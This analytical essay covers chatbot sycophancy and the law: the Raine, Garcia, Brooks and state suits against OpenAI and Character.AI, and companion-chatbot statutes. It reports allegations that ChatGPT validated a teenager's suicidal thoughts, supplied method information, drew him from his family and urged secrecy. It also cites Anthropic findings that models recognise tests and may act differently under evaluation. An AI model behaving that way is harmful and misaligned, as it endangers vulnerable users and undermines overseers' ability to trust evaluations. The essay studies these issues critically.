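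The scores come largely from simulated conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes about 4,100 sessions in which one Claude model tested the new model's behaviour and another scored it on several dozen traits. The company advises using the scores mainly to compare models, since they depend heavily on which scenarios it chose. The scores do not measure how many real users receive flattering advice.

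Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites results for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its test transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. Repeating the April count on real conversations with the current models would avoid the problem of models recognising tests, and would show how much ordinary users have gained.

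## Lawsuits and laws: Raine v. OpenAI and the rules on companion chatbots

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

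Companies choose what to publish about their chatbots, but in a lawsuit a judge can order them to hand over conversations, test results and internal messages. Lawsuits also raise the question of who should pay when a chatbot does harm by agreeing with a user, which research trials and company analyses cannot answer.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* gives their account, which no jury has yet judged. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry and history. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt no happiness and that life was meaningless. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated whatever he expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts. In April he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly replied that he did not owe anyone his survival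 and offered to help him write them a letter. The Raines also allege that it gave him information about methods of suicide.

Adam's parents also accuse ChatGPT of drawing him away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend". Adam later wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him. His parents say ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden.

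The Raines blame changes in OpenAI's rules for its models. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. Under the new rules, the model was supposed to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The new version still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

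The Raines argue that OpenAI gave up a firm refusal to keep people talking. The quoted rules support only part of that argument. A boy who writes that life is meaningless is not asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the 2022 rule might not have applied to many of Adam's conversations. It applies much more clearly to his alleged questions about methods, and those exchanges are probably the most damaging to OpenAI.

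The complaint also covers long chats. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A spokesperson also told Gizmodo this (*OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). The Raines cite test scores from the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a self-harm test that apparently used single questions, but only 73.5% on a newer test with several rounds of conversation. The drop suggests that the older test missed failures in ordinary use, though the newer prompts may also have been harder.

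The Raines call OpenAI's explanation that safeguards can degrade in long conversations a distraction. They say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and that the main fault was the instruction for ChatGPT to stay in the conversation.

OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but his parents say that nothing stopped the conversations or alerted them. Hundreds of flags from one account are much harder to dismiss as false alarms than a single flag. If Adam had sent 20,000 messages and the software wrongly flagged one in 500, it would have produced about 40 false alarms, far fewer than 377.

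### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 reply to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. TechSpot reports that OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, and accused the Raines of quoting the chats selectively.

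The figure of 100 referrals and the parents' account can both be accurate. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Even if each referral answered a different one of Adam's messages about suicide, roughly half of those messages could have received no referral. A referral also does little good if the next reply undermines it. The full transcript matters more than either side's count, and a court, unlike newspaper readers, can examine it.

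The misuse argument looks weaker. California's product law covers uses that a maker could reasonably foresee, as well as those it intended. OpenAI itself estimated that more than a million users a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a user in danger, whatever its terms of service said.

California has now grouped Raine with other cases in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

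### How flattery becomes a product defect

The Raines first have to show that ChatGPT is a product. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer took care, but it does not normally apply to services or to the ideas in a book. The complaint describes ChatGPT as a "mass-market product and/or product-like software" because OpenAI designs one model and supplies it in the same form to millions of people. OpenAI could reply that each conversation is different and that Adam received text, not a product.

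If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines must show a defect in its design. Under one of California's two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that no reasonable parent would expect a homework helper to become a teenager's confidant and then encourage his plans to die. Under the other, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater.

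Whether a safer alternative exists matters a great deal in weighing risks against benefits. OpenAI could fairly say that ChatGPT helps many distressed people, but that would not justify its flattery if a less flattering version would help them as much. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated a neutral chatbot's practical advice as highly as a sycophantic one's, though they felt less understood by the neutral one. The Raines propose a blunter alternative, in which the chatbot ends conversations about self-harm, and note that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted material outright.

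They also accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users about risks it knew or could have known about, including dependence and the weakness of its safeguards. For this claim, they must show that a warning would have made a difference. Labelling advice as AI-generated did little to protect people from flattery in the Stanford experiments, so a label might not have protected Adam. His parents' better argument is that a warning would have led them to monitor or prevent his use.

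In their negligence claims, the Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to launch GPT-4o sooner and overruled objections from its safety team. Internal records will be important to these claims because chat transcripts don't show what ChatGPT's developers knew.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

All of these claims require proof of causation. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one. It need not have been the only cause, but it is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI can use this to argue that he might have died anyway, while his parents can argue that he was the kind of user who most needed a chatbot to send him to other people.

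Statistics alone are unlikely to settle such a dispute. A civil plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If heavy chatbot use multiplied the risk of some harm by R, roughly (R − 1)/R of the cases among heavy users would not have happened otherwise. That would be a third of the cases if R were 1.5, and R would have to exceed 2 before chatbot use was the more likely explanation for a given case. No study has established a value of R for suicide or psychosis, and most trials found small average effects on well-being. The plaintiffs therefore depend on transcripts, which show what a particular chatbot told a particular person and how that person responded.

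A transcript can also be misleading. Adam's use rose from less than an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours in March 2025, and his parents link the rise to the February change in OpenAI's rules. His worsening distress could also have made him write more. OpenAI has the data to compare his chats with those of similar users before and after February, which would help separate the two explanations.

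### The free-speech defence in Garcia v. Character Technologies

An earlier case showed how a chatbot company might use the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders.

In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment bars injury claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). American courts have often rejected suits that blame a song, film or game for a death, partly because such suits could make publishers afraid to release anything disturbing. The company also cited its users' right to receive speech,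 which applies whether or not a chatbot has rights.

Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in it. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that helped bring the case, says she also kept Google and both founders of Character Technologies as defendants. Her decision did not settle for other courts the constitutional question of whether chatbot output is speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court will rule on that question in her case.

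Flattery is hard to classify under Conway's distinction between design and ideas. A missing age check or a faulty alarm is plainly a design problem. Rewarding a chatbot for answers that users like is also a design decision, but it does harm through the sentences the chatbot produces. A plaintiff can challenge the training and testing that made agreement so common instead of asking the court to judge each sentence. To prove causation, however, the plaintiff still has to point to particular sentences and what they led someone to do.

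OpenAI now uses the same defence in a Florida federal case, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025 to plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the court OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

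### Brooks and the coordinated California cases

Allan Brooks was one of seven plaintiffs or families who sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). In his *Amended Complaint* (2025), he accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and selling it without a warning. He makes much the same product, negligence and unfair-competition claims as the Raines, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

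Brooks's case is a clearer test of whether the law covers flattery. The Raines allege that ChatGPT provided information about suicide methods, which would be dangerous in any tone. Brooks alleges that praise and false reassurance about a mathematical theory harmed him. If he wins, other users could sue over sycophancy that did not involve self-harm. His damages may be harder to prove, because he has to put a value on harm to his reputation and a mental health crisis.

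On 3 February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions of law and fact. Coordination puts suits from several counties before one court for the stages before trial, so plaintiffs do not each have to fight over the same documents and experts. It does not merge or decide the claims. Of the first eight cases, five involved deaths and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

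By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could be 50 or more. Microsoft is also a defendant. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects litigation that could last for years. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

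Some of the newer cases involve harms that less flattery would not prevent. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes a suit filed that October over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide and had no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that is right, the chatbot introduced the harmful idea instead of agreeing with one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another case, brought by parents whose daughter had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

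People who never used the chatbot are suing too. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Her *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of designing GPT-4o "to never say no" and alleges that the chatbot reinforced the man's belief that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing and to provide copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI would find it harder to use its terms of use against her, because she had not agreed to them for those conversations.

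The coordination of lawsuits in California does not cover federal courts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT, and the two deaths have led to separate cases. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the case about Soelberg's death while the state case about his mother's death went ahead. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

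### The suits by state governments

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. They coordinated the filings, share lawyers and used long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

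The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples of harm include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. They also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and to its collection of children's data.

A state that sues over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. It can instead compare what OpenAI told parents with what the company knew. The suits are therefore less directly about flattery. The states use sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. They may have trouble proving that intention, since the dependence looks more like a by-product than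 a goal. It would be easier to show that OpenAI knew about the flattery and still advertised the product as trustworthy.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general addressed sycophancy more directly in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and the maker of Replika, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, allow independent audits, publish the results and notify users who had been exposed to them. They also wanted the companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

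Testing before release would address the gap that let OpenAI's flattering update reach users in April 2025. But a letter from attorneys general cannot create a legal duty. They warned that harmful outputs might break existing state laws, but a company that disagrees can wait for them to sue.

### What the chatbot laws require

Legislators have written narrower rules. The table compares three state laws with the European Union's AI Act and the draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

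| Measure | Covers | Main requirements | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's therapy law | Therapy services | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may use AI for support tasks but not to conduct therapy | In force since August 2025 |
| New York's companion law | AI companions that simulate a lasting relationship | Procedure for users who mention suicide; notice that the companion is not human, repeated every three hours | In force since November 2025 |
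| California's SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Published suicide-prevention procedure; notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; extra protection for known minors | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | Notice that the user is dealing with AI; ban on seriously harmful manipulation | Ban since February 2025; notice since August 2026 |
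| China's draft rules | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally | No designing for dependence; reminder after two hours; human takeover in a suicide crisis | Published December 2025 |

SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Companies must also take steps to keep sexual content from those users. From July 2027, they must report to the state on how they handle suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion law, and penalties run up to $15,000 a day.

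Whether these laws apply to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT depends on their definitions. California's law covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer-service bots and some video game characters. ChatGPT could well qualify. New York's law defines a companion as a system that remembers users, asks unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a conversation about personal matters, so it is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT. Illinois can fine a company up to $10,000 for offering AI therapy, but the ban probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that does not present itself as a therapist.

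In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. In December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. His order also called for a national law that would leave state rules on child safety in place, which puts state rules protecting adults at greater risk.

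Neither disclosure nor a crisis procedure would clearly have helped in the best-known cases. Brooks knew that ChatGPT was a machine. On a day when he used it for ten hours, New York's law would have required one notice at the start and three later, none of them about his theory. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so a law that required only referrals might have changed little. California's break reminders could have interrupted Adam's longest sessions if OpenAI had known his age.

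### Does any rule reach flattery?

The three state laws in the table do not prohibit flattery. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that provision. A second California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating their beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or their safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it was so broad that it might end up banning minors from using such chatbots at all. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, is narrower. The techniques it prohibits for minors include excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use.

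The EU's ban on manipulation also protects adults, and it covers techniques that distort a person's behaviour even if the company did not intend that. But the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion app's needy reply to a goodbye might count as manipulative, but praise for a weak business plan almost certainly would not, unless a regulator could show that the company had purposely trained the chatbot to mislead people.

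China's draft targets dependence more directly. It prohibits providers from adopting psychological control or the replacement of human contact as a design goal, and from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Banning goals leaves a gap, because a company that rewards its chatbot for high ratings could make users dependent without aiming to. The draft also covers political content and national security, so it would give the government more control over chatbots than protecting users requires.

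For now, product liability may address ordinary flattery more effectively than most of these rules. A jury can consider whether a design was defective without a statute that defines sycophancy. But it can do so only after a serious injury, and only if the injured person can afford to sue or finds a lawyer who will work for a share of the damages. Someone who loses a friend over a chatbot's one-sided advice is unlikely to afford a lawsuit or find such a lawyer.

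### The case against regulation

Strict rules could take help away from people who have nobody else to ask. Brandon Estrella credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, and some people who ask Claude about health or legal problems say they cannot reach or afford a professional. A company that fears lawsuits could train its chatbot to end every conversation about despair, which would cut off a very large number of people, including many who were getting sensible replies.

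A chatbot can redirect people without refusing to respond. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it is not human and cannot give them the support they need. It would also ask them to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text 988, the national crisis line. The Raines cite this proposal in their complaint. Nobody has shown in a trial whether this approach would save more lives than a longer supportive conversation, so lawmakers should be wary of writing the exact wording into a statute.

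This objection is also weaker against rules on flattery than against rules on subject matter, because a chatbot can discuss grief or debt at length without telling the user he is right about everything.

Vagueness is a more serious problem, because a company needs to know in advance what it must avoid, and researchers still measure sycophancy in several incompatible ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini scored the same replies, their scores differed so much that the replies meant to avoid sycophancy would have met a legal limit of 0.1 on the scale according to one model but exceeded it according to the other. Requiring companies to run several published tests and disclose the results would avoid a single arbitrary threshold, though companies might train their models to pass the tests.

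Rules about when chatbots may agree with users also raise harder free-speech problems than notices do. A ban on validating false or harmful beliefs would require officials to decide which beliefs those are, whereas a notice that a chatbot is a machine states a plain fact. Claude was most often sycophantic about spirituality, and a government should be especially reluctant to tell a chatbot when to disagree on that subject. Adults may also want encouragement and knowingly ask for it. A state would have a stronger case against a company that advertised honest advice while training its model to please users.

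Liability could discourage openness as well. The Raines rely on OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can degrade and on the company's own published test results. Using such documents in court is reasonable, but a cautious company lawyer may decide it is safer not to run the next test or not to publish the results. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the tests compulsory, so that companies couldn't protect themselves by not testing.
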